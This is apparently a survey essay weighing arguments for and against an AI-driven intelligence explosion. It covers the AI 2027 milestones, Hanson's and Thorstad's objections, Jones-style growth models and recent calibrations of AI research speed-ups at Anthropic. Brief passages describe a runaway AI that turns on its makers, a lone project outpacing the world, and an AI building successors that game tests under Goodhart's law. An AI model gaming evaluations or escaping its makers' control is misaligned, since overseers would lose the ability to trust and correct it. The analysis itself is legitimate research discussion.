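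Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that software improvements alone can probably accelerate AI progress. It finds that AI software has likely been improving faster than research effort had to grow to sustain that improvement. If AI supplied all the research effort, each software improvement would then increase that effort by more than the next improvement required. On this model, the first systems able to fully automate AI development could produce far more advanced ones within months, even with fixed computing power.

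### The warning of September 2026

Chan and colleagues' paper, published on 28 September 2026, is the most prominent statement of the case so far. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the methods behind today's AI, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. They wrote in a personal capacity, according to Stan's *The window for action may close* (2026). Several know more than outsiders about AI research inside the companies, but they also have reasons to think highly of their employers' technology.

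The paper defines an intelligence explosion as a dramatic acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. Because this definition concerns the rate of progress, an explosion could begin well before anyone had built a superintelligence. According to the paper, AI is on track to automate most, and possibly all, AI research within a few years. It cites tentative extrapolations suggesting that AI could complete months-long research projects by mid-2028.

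Their most specific estimate is that the pace of AI progress would increase tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation, if the returns on research matched historical estimates and no other bottleneck appeared. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. If the pace rose by the same percentage every month, those eighteen months would contain almost six years of progress at today's pace. That would be extraordinary, but still slow enough for countries to hold elections while it happened.

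Both conditions matter, and the authors call the evidence preliminary, mixed and in some cases indirect. They rate the main obstacles quite differently:

- **Diminishing returns.** Historical data suggest that a growing AI workforce would outrun the increasing difficulty of research, but the data are limited and the models simplified.
- **Computing power.** The evidence is mixed. If useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data available suggest that software alone can't produce an explosion.
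- **Training data.** AI can generate its own practice material in fields such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer quickly. In biology, it may have to wait for slow and expensive experiments.
- **Tasks AI can't do.** A theoretical model that includes both software and hardware suggests that fast enough automation could overcome this obstacle. Nobody has good data on which tasks will remain.
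- **Slow processes.** There is no direct evidence on how far these would hold things up. Training a leading model can take three months or more.

The paper concludes that there is a "coherent pathway" to an explosion that fits the existing evidence. This is a fairly modest conclusion, since a pathway can fit the evidence either because the evidence supports it or because there is too little evidence to rule it out. For several of these obstacles, the second explanation is closer to the truth. The paper also says that productivity gains from automation haven't yet reached the level needed to set off an explosion, but that newer systems are probably getting close.

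Even if AI research did explode, the rest of the world might not keep up. According to the paper, AI could become superhuman at mathematics or hacking long before it was superhuman at everything. Even a generally superhuman system might have to wait for laboratory experiments, specialized materials and regulators before it could speed up technology much. World output could therefore keep growing at close to its old rate for a while after AI progress had sped up.

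### The stages of AI 2027

The most detailed forecast of this kind accompanies *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published with four co-authors in April 2025. In the scenario, a fictional American company builds AI that takes over more and more of its research. The forecast sets four milestones in this process and gives each a speed-up, meaning how many times faster the company's AI software improves than it would with human staff alone.

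| Milestone | What the AI can do | Speed-up | Time needed for a year of human-only progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | any coding task the company's best engineer can do, but faster and more cheaply | 5 times | 10 weeks |
| Superhuman AI researcher | the whole job of the best human AI researcher, but faster and more cheaply | 25 times | 2 weeks |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, far better than the best human | 250 times | a day and a half |
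| Superintelligence | every cognitive task, far better than the best human | 2,000 times | under four and a half hours |

In the scenario, the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. The forecasters' central estimate was that superintelligence would follow about a year later, with a wide margin of error. They estimated how long human researchers would need to get from each milestone to the next, then shortened that time according to how much AI was speeding up the work. If the speed-up rises from 5 times to 25 times over four months, growing by the same percentage each week, the company gets through about four years of human-only research in those four months, without needing any extraordinary discovery.

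The early numbers are easier to assess than the later ones because people can watch AI speed up programming and debate whether a fivefold increase in research speed is plausible. Nobody has seen research of any kind speed up 250 times, so the later figures depend largely on the forecasters' judgement about minds much better than their own. The later figures also assume much faster acceleration than Chan and colleagues' calculation, which allows about eighteen months after full automation for the pace to increase tenfold. *AI 2027* allows about a year for the speed-up to grow 400-fold, starting when AI can do only the coding.

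By Christiano's definition, the takeoff in *AI 2027* would almost certainly be fast. If superintelligence arrives a year after the superhuman coder, the world economy has no time to complete a four-year doubling between them. For the takeoff to count as slow, the economy would have to have been growing at 19% a year since well before the superhuman coder. Christiano and Kokotajlo's team both expect continuous progress, but they disagree about how long weaker AI will have to change the world before stronger AI replaces it.

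### Where this differs from a takeoff in days

The continuous view allows for extremely fast progress at the end. Fitting ten years of research into three days requires a speed-up of about 1,200 times, and the last stage of *AI 2027* goes beyond that. But the company in the scenario first spends months at speed-ups of five, 25 and 250 times. For the whole takeoff to last days, AI would have to go from helping researchers modestly to outpacing them a thousandfold almost immediately.

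Christiano argued that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky agreed on the order but thought the gap might be a month, or even an hour. He pointed again to chain reactions, which behave very differently with a multiplier of 0.999 than with 1.001.

He is right about chain reactions, but people keep contributing to AI research, so a company would notice large gains before the multiplier reached one. How much warning it got would depend on how fast the multiplier rose. A rise from 0.5 to 1 over three years would give plenty of warning, but the same rise over a weekend would give almost none. Christiano's argument establishes that the intermediate stages exist, but working out how long they last requires evidence about actual AI research.

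Training time is probably the best reason to expect a takeoff to take months. If every new generation needs a three-month training run, four generations take a year. Chan and colleagues mention that a company could get around this by continuing to improve one model after its main training, or by using more efficient methods to reach the same level with less training. A tenfold gain in efficiency would cut a three-month run to nine days, and a hundredfold gain would cut it to less than one. But a company competing to build the best model might prefer to keep training for three months and get a much better system. A takeoff in days therefore needs either enormous efficiency gains before it starts or a system that can improve itself repeatedly without full retraining.

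People outside an AI company might not see the intermediate stages. AI companies use their newest systems internally first, and Chan and colleagues warn that a company could automate much of its research without outsiders knowing. Current reporting rules either don't adequately cover such internal use or don't specify what companies must report. Economic statistics wouldn't show it either if the AI were used for research instead of products. The staff might watch the acceleration build for a year before the company released the result and everyone else learned about it.

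## The case against an intelligence explosion

Critics of the intelligence explosion reject different parts of it, and a fact that refutes one critic may be irrelevant to the next.

Some doubt that AI will ever accelerate its own development. A blogger at Econlib (2013), an economics site, agreed with Hanson that a superintelligence would arrive gradually and in many places, but was surprised that Hanson found superintelligence plausible at all. People can imagine someone smart enough to keep making himself smarter, the blogger wrote, but "observation is a better way to learn about the world than imagination." That was a fair reply to a thought experiment, but it is weaker now that AI companies use AI in their own research.

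Others expect AI research to speed up but think the acceleration will fade. AI might make research five or ten times as fast, but then the pace would stop rising because the remaining problems are too hard or the remaining human and physical steps are too slow. Most of the serious arguments against an explosion support this position.

Still others doubt that present methods lead to superintelligence, however quickly companies refine them. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus have argued for years that language models alone won't reach human-level intelligence. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) accepts that AI systems are starting to build themselves but denies that automating AI research is enough to produce superintelligence. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable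 once people aim at it. For example, an AI that judged its successors by test scores might build systems that did very well on the tests but were little better at anything else.

Doubts about language models mainly bear on when a takeoff could start. Even if LeCun and Marcus are both right, an explosion could still follow once somebody finds a better method.

### Hanson's many small innovations

Hanson accepts that AI will be a big part of the world when it arrives. Since 2008 he has disputed a "local" explosion, in which one project outgrows everybody else. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes his description of this scenario. A small team discovers a powerful new design for AI, keeps it secret and uses it to make further discoveries. Within days to months, its system is better at innovation or theft than the rest of the world put together, even though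 the rest of the world also has AI and is trying to innovate and guard its property. Hanson thought this looked "suspiciously like a super-villain comic book plot".

Hanson's main reason for doubting an intelligence explosion is that intelligence has no single part that a team could improve. He compares brains to cities and economies, which work well because of many useful details rather than a clever overall plan. He argues that people who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others because each task uses many separate parts of the brain, and different tasks share many of those parts, not because there is a single underlying ability. If he is right, a much better mind needs improvements to hundreds or thousands of components, more than one insight could supply.

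Hanson also appeals to the history of innovation. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in September 2019, he said the key question is how "lumpy" progress is, meaning how much of it comes in a few large jumps. He said that in every academic field, highly cited papers account for a fairly small share of all citations. The best locomotives haven't improved perfectly smoothly since about 1800, but the biggest jumps make up a small fraction of the total gain.

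This limits how far a lone project can pull ahead. Suppose 1,000 teams each find one improvement a month and share it. If one team stops sharing but still uses the other 999 teams' work, its lead grows by only one improvement a month, or two if it doubles its research speed. To keep up without using anyone else's work, it would have to become 999 times as fast.

In his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson imagined a company called UberTool telling investors that it would develop tools that improve one another, keep them private and eventually overtake every other firm. Toolmakers have always used tools to make better tools, and none has taken over the economy, so a sensible investor would want to know what makes this company different. Yudkowsky discussed Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, whose laboratory deliberately used its own inventions to speed up its work. He thought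 Engelbart's tools had added too little to what the human researchers could already do, whereas an AI improving itself would be improving the researcher.

*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* objects to another part of Hanson's case, his habit of extrapolating long-run trends in economic growth. To predict whether a huge nuclear bomb dropped on New York would wipe out humanity, people would reason from what such a bomb does, and would learn little from the world economy's growth record. This is a good criticism of trend-fitting, but it doesn't address the claim about separate components, which is itself a claim about how intelligence works.

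If progress consists of thousands of small improvements, a company with a million AI researchers can look for thousands of them, so AI research could accelerate enormously without any single great insight. Hanson also said in 2019 that most of the value in tools lies in specific ones and that intelligence should be no exception, but companies now train one general language model and use it for translation, programming and law.

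Hanson's argument still works against the idea of a lone genius machine in a basement, and it puts the burden of proof on anyone who expects one project to outpace the others. The size of that burden depends on how many teams there are and how much they share. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson listed fifteen considerations in a single paragraph. A reader complained that the works he cited were much less conclusive than his wording, and Muehlhauser agreed.

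### The burden of proof

Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that AI may come close to human intelligence. He objects to advocates' assumption that a long period of accelerating growth will then leave machines many times more intelligent than people. In his 2022 working paper he called the growth assumptions "implausible", but in the version published in *Philosophical Studies* he calls them "undersupported". The later word describes his arguments better, since most of them show that advocates haven't made their case, not that they are wrong.

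He starts from the principle that an improbable claim needs strong evidence, and he uses growth rates to show how improbable this one is. A quantity that grows by 2% a year takes almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold, while one that doubles every two years takes twenty. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in seven and a half months, reaches a thousand times its starting level just before month 18, and then goes to infinity. Growth that reaches infinity at a definite date is called hyperbolic.

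Accelerating growth usually stops eventually. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a famous model from 1960 fitted the trend with a hyperbolic curve that reached infinity in 2026. The actual population in 2026 is about eight billion. The United Nations projection that Thorstad cites shows it levelling off at around 11 billion by 2100.

Hanson reaches a similar conclusion by counting assumptions. In *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023), he put the chance of a runaway AI that turns on its makers at much less than 1%. This scenario requires five conditions: an AI finds a far faster way to improve itself, the method works for a very wide range of tasks, it keeps working over many orders of magnitude, the AI becomes an agent with goals of its own, and those goals then change radically. If each condition had a one-in-four chance and they were independent, the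 scenario would have about one chance in a thousand.

One commenter replied that two of the assumptions are correlated. The estimate is very sensitive to such correlation. The assumptions about agency and changing goals also concern what the AI does with its abilities, not how fast they grow. If those two are dropped, and two of the other three are always true or false together, the same one-in-four odds give a one-in-sixteen chance.

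The best answer to Thorstad is that not all economists find rapid acceleration so improbable. If new ideas raise output and AI can produce ideas, standard models of long-run growth allow a feedback loop. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites Erdil and Besiroglu's review of twelve arguments for and against "explosive growth", meaning growth roughly ten times faster than today's. Erdil and Besiroglu gave it even odds by the end of the century, but were very uncertain.

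This is enough to make faster growth a normal hypothesis, but not the kind of explosion Thorstad has in mind. An economy growing at 30% a year, about ten times the usual rate, would still need 26 years to grow a thousandfold. Anyone who expects that much progress in AI within months needs evidence about AI research in particular.

### Ideas that get harder to find

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without putting anything back. The first fish are easy to catch, and the ones left are warier and deeper down. A billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) produced over forty drugs approved by American regulators in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries increased their spending on agricultural research by more than 60%, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%.

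Once the easy solutions to a problem have been found, further progress is harder for machines as well as people. Thorstad does concede that AI would be better than people at mastering a huge body of existing knowledge, and the need to do this is one reason human research slows down.

His main example from computing is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Between 1971 and 2014, the research needed to keep up that pace rose eighteenfold. But the same figures can also be read as support for an explosion. The industry got about 21 doublings in that time, so each one took only about 14% more research than the one before. If AI software behaved the same way, each doubling of its efficiency would double the AI workforce but raise the research needed for the next one by only about 14%, so each doubling would come sooner than the last.

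Chips differ from AI software, and twice as many researchers may do much less than twice as much research. But the chip example shows why falling research productivity doesn't settle whether an explosion is possible. Both sides accept that productivity falls, and Thorstad notes that many models of an explosion already include this. The two sides disagree about whether research effort would grow faster than the difficulty of making progress. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes the evidence on software as mixed but says the returns to research could plausibly be high enough for runaway improvement.

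Thorstad's argument is stronger about the long run, because nobody has data on AI research far beyond the present level. Today's favourable rate might last for only three doublings, or for as many as thirty.

### Bottlenecks and experiments

If a company can't speed up one tenth of a process, the whole process can become at most ten times as fast. Thorstad takes this point from the economist Philippe Aghion and his colleagues, and concludes that an intelligence explosion requires speeding up everything. The best search algorithms may already be near their theoretical limits, and companies can't make mines, power stations and chip factories thousands of times more efficient overnight.

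This is a strong argument against a takeoff in days, but a much weaker one against the continuous acceleration that Davidson or Chan and colleagues describe, because they have in mind a speed-up of about tenfold. The slow tenth can also shrink as AI learns to do more of it.

Luuk (2026) argues in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* that experiments take time, however clever the scientist is. New drugs need weeks or months of toxicity tests and then years of clinical trials. Archimedes was brilliant, but he couldn't have discovered relativity, because he lacked the mathematics and the measurements that led to it.

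Luuk tested the idea with a simulation in which an agent looks for useful discoveries among dead ends. In the hardest cases, there are nine times as many dead ends as useful discoveries. Some discoveries become testable only after others. Luuk represents the agent's intelligence as a fixed probability of picking the most valuable test available. Otherwise the agent picks at random. The probability is 10% for a "regular" agent and 90% for a "superintelligent" one.

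The advantage of intelligence depends on how many tests are worth running. If *r* is the share of useful tests and *β* is the agent's intelligence, its chance of choosing a useful one is

> β + (1 − β) × r

When half the tests are useful, the superintelligent agent has a 95% chance of choosing a useful one, 1.7 times the regular agent's 55%. When one in a hundred is useful, the ratio is 8.3. It can never exceed nine, the ratio of 90% to 10%. Even an agent that always chose perfectly needed 902 units of time when each test took 100 units, compared with 9.4 when each took one.

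The ceiling of nine follows from Luuk's definition of intelligence and isn't a discovery about the world. Nobody can choose the best test more than 100% of the time, so an agent that chooses it 10% of the time can improve at most tenfold. Real scientists can also use intelligence to design a quicker test or to settle several questions with one experiment, which the simulation leaves out. The result about slow tests is more convincing because it depends only on some experiments taking a minimum amount of time.

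Luuk makes an exception for purely digital work, where trial and error can run at the speed of a computer. Much of AI research is digital, so his argument applies more to how soon a superintelligence could invent new weapons or medicines than to how soon AI could improve itself, unless computing power for experiments runs short.

### Physical limits

Thorstad's fourth argument is that the laws of physics eventually limit growth. Packing more transistors into the same area produces more heat than a chip can safely shed. The smallest transistors are about ten times as wide as an atom, and at that size quantum effects start to interfere. New chip factories cost billions of dollars. Most experts he cites thought Moore's law would end within the decade or had already ended.

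*Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* (2018) adds that a superintelligence might design much faster ways to build factories, but it couldn't use them until it had built the first factories with existing equipment.

Physical limits are weak evidence against a takeoff unless someone shows that they lie close to human intelligence. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, far less than a data centre uses, so a great deal of intelligence is evidently possible with very little power. A company can also improve its software without smaller transistors. The limits matter much more for an explosion that needs better chips and more of them.

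### Intelligence and computing power

Computers' power has grown much faster than their intelligence. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many, but hardly anyone would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. Thorstad also cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling by Neil Thompson and colleagues. In each field, performance improved only linearly as computing power grew exponentially.

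Whether an improvement is linear depends on the scale used to measure it. In chess, for example, strength is measured in Elo points, and a player with a 400-point lead is expected to score ten times as much as the opponent. With an 800-point lead the ratio is a hundred to one, and with 1,200 it is a thousand to one. A program that gains 400 Elo points every few years is therefore improving linearly in Elo but exponentially in its odds against a fixed opponent.

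Thorstad invited his opponents to name a plausible measure of performance that has grown exponentially, and said that nobody had. A serious candidate now is the length of the tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take a human expert. But a task that takes twice as long isn't necessarily twice as hard.

None of these scales establishes how much better an AI gets at AI research, which the self-improvement loop depends on. If each equal step in research skill takes ten times as much computing power, an AI that doubles its efficiency gains less than a third of a step. It can still set off an explosion, but only if that gain speeds up research enough that the next doubling takes less time. Thorstad is right that more hardware doesn't guarantee this.

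### Chalmers and Bostrom

Thorstad uses these arguments against the two best-known philosophical defences. Chalmers supported his proportionality thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. Thorstad replies that this is one observation from the beginning of computing, before the easy ideas had been used up, so it can't show that the thesis stays true through dozens of generations.

The example also wrongly equates intelligence with design skill. Some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but didn't design computers. Chalmers could avoid the problem by talking only about design skill, but Turing's machines had no obvious ability to design anything. This part of the objection is weaker now because today's AI systems do help design their successors, so researchers can measure whether better systems contribute proportionately more.

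Thorstad considers some of Bostrom's reasons for expecting easy improvement plausible but modest. An AI could read the whole Library of Congress, for example, but humanity already has the Library of Congress and isn't superintelligent. Other reasons, such as the possibility that one clever software insight is all that is missing, restate the hope without giving evidence for it. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* makes a similar objection to Bostrom's suggestion that the gap between a dull human and a brilliant one is tiny on the full scale of possible minds. Even if the gap is tiny, we can't tell from that how long AI would take to cross it. A reader answered, reasonably, that a shorter distance should usually take less time.

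Bostrom mistakenly assumed that the effort needed to double computing power every 18 months had stayed roughly constant, which would mean that improvement gets easier in proportion to the level already reached. Thorstad points out that the effort behind Moore's law rose eighteenfold.

This correction changes little by itself. Bostrom defined difficulty as the effort needed to add one unit of intelligence. If each transistor counts as a unit, the industry was adding about three million times as many units a year at the end of the period as at the beginning, while effort rose only eighteenfold, so the effort per unit still fell enormously. If each doubling counts as a unit, the effort per unit rose eighteenfold. The objection therefore succeeds only if transistor counts greatly overstate intelligence. They almost certainly do, but without a better measure, Bostrom's history supports neither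 an explosion nor a slowdown.

### Sceptical predictions that failed

Some of the sceptics' forecasts now look poor. In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson wrote that new designs for AI were becoming increasingly rare. A year later, researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. In 2023, Hanson considered it unlikely that an AI would become an agent rather than remain a tool. Luuk describes companies rapidly deploying AI agents that browse the web, use other software and run code, though these agents mostly pursue goals people give them.

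In 2019 Hanson thought human-level AI was at least a century away, and perhaps several. Nobody can refute that yet, but his reasons are much weaker now. He saw no sign that the current boom differed from earlier ones. He also said the most reliable judges were people with long and broad experience of AI, and that he would be very surprised if any of them thought the field was close to human-level AI. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio have that experience, and both signed Chan and colleagues' warning that AI may soon automate most of its own research.

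These failures undermine the view that AI will stay weak for a long time. They do much less to undermine the view that acceleration will fade, because Thorstad assumed from the start that AI might approach human intelligence. A system that writes excellent code can still face harder problems each year, wait for experiments and need ten times the computing power for its next step. Hanson's doubts that there will be a lone winner don't depend on his predicted dates either.

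Robin Hanson told AI Impacts that examples of one innovation greatly improving a system could change his mind about intelligence. The transformer might be one. But companies needed years, larger computers, more data and many smaller fixes to turn it into the systems they sell today. Hanson had said that big insights usually need many small ones to make them work.

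## Does AI research get harder faster than AI researchers multiply?

Thorstad and Forethought disagree about whether growth in the AI workforce would outpace the rising difficulty of AI research. Most authors compare the two effects using a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain economic growth.

### The standard model

Suppose AI researchers make their own software twice as efficient, so that the same chips can run twice as many of them. Because some of them duplicate one another's efforts, say they do only 1.5 times as much useful work. The next doubling of efficiency is also harder. If it needs 1.4 times as much work as the last one, it takes 1.4 ÷ 1.5, or about 93%, as long, and research speeds up. If it needs 1.7 times as much work, it takes about 13% longer, and research slows down even though there are twice as many researchers.

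In symbols, Jones's model is

> dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

Here *A* is the efficiency of the software, d*A*/d*t* is how fast it improves, *L* is the number of researchers and δ is a constant for how productive each of them is. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much researchers duplicate each other's work. Doubling the number of researchers multiplies their useful work by 2^λ, so λ is 1 if nobody duplicates anything and about 0.58 in the example. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Each doubling of efficiency needs 2^β times as much work as the one before, and β is about 0.49 in the example.

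With a fixed number of researchers, growth slows whenever β is above zero. Thorstad's figures for crops and computer chips suggest that it usually is. Jones argued that economic growth had stayed steady because better technology allowed the population to grow, which supplied more researchers.

An AI company wouldn't have to wait for a new generation of people. If AI does all the research, the number of researchers equals the company's computing power, *C*, multiplied by the efficiency of its software, so *L* = *C*·*A*. With *C* fixed, the equation becomes

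> dA/dt = δ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

Let *p* stand for the new exponent on *A*, 1+λ−β. Growth accelerates if *p* is above 1, which is true exactly when λ is larger than β. In the example, *p* is about 1.1. According to Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff made the same substitution in 1985 to model AI researchers speeding up Moore's law.

Papers use the letter *r* for two different things. Ord uses it for 1+λ−β, while others use it for the ratio λ/β. Both are above 1 when λ is greater than β, so either one shows whether growth accelerates, but the ratio alone doesn't show how strongly. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, the ratio is 1.2 and 1+λ−β is 1.1. If λ and β are both half as large, the ratio is still 1.2, but 1+λ−β is only 1.05 and the acceleration is weaker.

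### How long a thousandfold improvement takes

Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes four months. In the model, each later doubling takes 2^(1−*p*) times as long as the one before. Ten doublings multiply efficiency by about a thousand.

| *p* | Each doubling, compared with the last | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 15% longer | 14 months | 81 months |
| 1.0 | the same | 4 months | 40 months |
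| 1.1 | 7% shorter | 2 months | 30 months |
| 1.3 | 19% shorter | 19 days | 19 months |

Even at 1.3, the thousandfold improvement takes more than a year and a half, most of it spent on the first few doublings, so none of the four cases is a takeoff in days. The cases are also hard to tell apart early on. The first three doublings take 14 months at 0.8 and 10 months at 1.3, and a new training method or a delayed data centre could easily hide that difference.

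When *p* is above 1, the doublings shorten so that infinitely many fit into a finite time, which is 60 months when *p* is 1.1 and 21 months when it is 1.3. Mathematicians call the end of that time a singularity, and Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reserve "intelligence explosion" for growth that reaches one. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real AI to reach a singularity. Some limit would slow growth first, and the curve would be the lower part of an S. But the model could still be accurate over an enormous range of abilities before that limit. When *p* is 1.3, the second thousandfold improvement would take only about ten weeks.

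Ord also shows that growth can keep accelerating without reaching a singularity. The equation raises *A* to a power mainly because powers are convenient. If instead the second doubling took half as long as the first, the third took a third as long as the first, and so on, the total time for all the doublings would have no limit, so efficiency would never become infinite. Growth would still be very fast. With a first doubling of four months, a thousand doublings would take about 30 months. A singularity is also harder to reach than the equation suggests, because the time for one turn of the loop would have to shrink towards zero.

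### What past growth suggests

Nobody can observe λ or β directly, but economists can estimate their ratio from past growth. If a technology and the research effort behind it both grew at steady rates, the extra effort must have just made up for the extra difficulty. λ/β then equals the growth rate of the technology divided by the growth rate of the effort. Thorstad's figures for computer chips give a ratio of about 5, since the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled about four times.

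For AI software, the ratio seems to be much closer to 1. Forethought found that it was probably above 1, but measured research effort by the number of researchers, leaving out the computing power they used for experiments. If computing power grew faster than the number of researchers, total effort did too, and the true ratio is lower.

Cunningham and colleagues include computing power in research effort. Ideally they would weight the growth of each input by its share of spending, but the leading companies don't publish those shares. Staff numbers at these companies have grown two- to threefold a year and the total supply of AI chips has grown 3.3-fold, so they assume that effort has tripled every year. They assume that training efficiency has also tripled every year, so that training a system of a given ability takes a third as much computing power as it did the year before. Under these assumptions,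 the ratio is 1, which is the threshold.

That result could easily be too high or too low. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of the yearly gain in efficiency that range from 1.5-fold to tenfold. If effort triples every year, the ratio could be between about 0.4 and 2.1. The economist Karthik Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) estimates the ratio at 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. The historical data therefore don't strongly support either side.

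Some results look like evidence against an explosion but are only about β. For example, Cunningham and colleagues cite Forethought and an earlier study by Ege Erdil and colleagues as finding that software progress doesn't accelerate when research effort is constant. This finding is compatible with a ratio above 1, because research effort doesn't stay constant once the software does the research.

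The ratio also comes from a period when extra researchers were mostly people with different educations and ideas. Copies of one AI might duplicate far more of one another's work. The futurist Ramez Naam, in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, argues that running many AI agents in parallel helps to get through many problems quickly but helps much less with harder problems, where the gains shrink fast and may stop. In Jones's model, this would mean that λ falls as the number of copies grows. Naam says he has fewer experiments to go on than he would like. AI research also includes plenty of work that is easy to divide up, such as fixing code or trying hundreds of settings, so the result for single hard problems probably overstates the difficulty. But if he is even partly right, estimates of λ/β based on human researchers make an explosion look more likely than it is.

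### Fifteen per cent for every point

All of this describes what would happen if AI did all the research. Cunningham and colleagues estimate how close the loop is to sustaining itself now by dividing it into three steps. Better algorithms make AI systems more capable, more capable systems add to research effort, and more effort leads to better algorithms. For each step they estimate an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1%, then multiply the three elasticities. If the product is above 1, AI progress can keep speeding up even when human labour and computing power stop growing.

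Cunningham and colleagues already have a value of 1 for the step from research effort to better algorithms. For the step from algorithms to capability, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organization Epoch AI compiles from many tests. In the past, doubling the computing power used to train a system has added about 4.5 points to its score, and they assume that doubling the efficiency of the algorithms does the same. For the loop to be strong enough, those 4.5 points have to at least double the research effort, which is an increase of roughly 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7. The loop at Anthropic, which makes both, would have been strong enough if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 had made its research roughly 15% more productive.

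Cunningham and colleagues compare this threshold with the previous year and a half. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the coding tool Claude Code in February 2025, nobody had shown conclusively that AI made programmers faster. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic's own engineers estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so a fourfold gain is about 9% a point. Reaching the threshold over the same period would have required about a tenfold gain.

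The fourfold figure is very likely too high, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge. It also measures how much more people think they get done, and their work is only part of what goes into research. But 9% is an average, and the latest points are probably worth more than the earlier ones. A slightly better chatbot in 2020 did nothing for AI research, while a slightly better coding agent now saves researchers time every day. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is still below the threshold but is getting stronger and could cross it soon.

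Their conclusion also depends on which estimate of efficiency growth they use. The table keeps their other assumptions, including that research effort triples each year. "Pretraining" is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | λ/β | Gain in research productivity needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (pretraining, small models) | 0.4 | 42% |
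| 2.5-fold (pretraining, largest models) | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3-fold (the estimate they use) | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold (all stages of training) | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10-fold (all stages of training) | 2.1 | 7% |

In the last row, a return of 9% is already above the threshold. The tenfold estimate may well be wrong, but it is one of the more recent ones and covers the later stages of training, where companies have lately made much of their progress. "Not yet" is a reasonable reading of the evidence, but far from certain.

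The nonprofit METR, where Tom Cunningham works, published higher productivity figures in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026). According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff using Anthropic's best internal model said in informal polls that it made them about twelve times as productive, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with an older model. A doubling would put the loop above the 15% threshold if the two models are less than about 4.5 points apart. But Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up a company by the same amount.

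METR also estimated that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast as before. As in the earlier example of improvements that trigger further ones, a loop with half the strength required to reach the threshold would eventually be enough to produce this speedup.

The calibration leaves out another way AI can speed up its own development. More capable systems earn more money, which pays for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues use a more general 2026 model by Davidson and others to show that the strengths of such loops add up. A research loop with a strength of 0.6 and a financial loop with a strength of 0.5 could together sustain acceleration that neither could sustain alone. But the financial loop is slower, because customers first have to pay and factories have to deliver the chips.

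### Is the loop five to ten times too weak?

In an earlier post on the blog Noahpinion, Naam wrote that the loop would need to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Naam's main reason is that AI developers face diminishing returns at every step, and full automation wouldn't remove them. Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply a much smaller shortfall, since 15% is about 1.7 times 9%.

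The two estimates conflict less than they appear to. Cunningham and colleagues assumed the engineers' fourfold gain to see whether even that would be enough. The factor of 1.7 is therefore close to the smallest average shortfall their other figures allow, and the real shortfall is probably larger.

Their paper also describes a second way to estimate the middle step of the loop, using what companies spend. Based on older data, a system that scores one point higher is worth about as much to research as 15% to 30% more copies of the old one. How much this raises total research effort depends on the share of the research budget spent on running AI. If the share is a tenth, one more point raises total effort by only 1.5% to 3%, which is five to ten times too little. The tenth is only an illustration, because the companies don't publish the real share. But it shows that a lower estimate of how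 much AI now contributes is enough to explain a shortfall as large as Naam's, without a different theory.

If the shortfall exists because AI still does a small part of the work, automation will reduce it. On the same figures, an AI that supplied the whole research effort would bring the loop to between one and two times the threshold. AI's share of spending is probably rising fast. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months, though it can't have started above 1%. Naam's estimate is best read as describing the loop in 2026, and it gives much less reason to think that a fully automated loop would fall short.

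Naam expects AI to improve itself without human help at some point, but he doubts that this will produce runaway superintelligence without a major conceptual breakthrough. He notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he might be underestimating it too.

### More researchers or better ones

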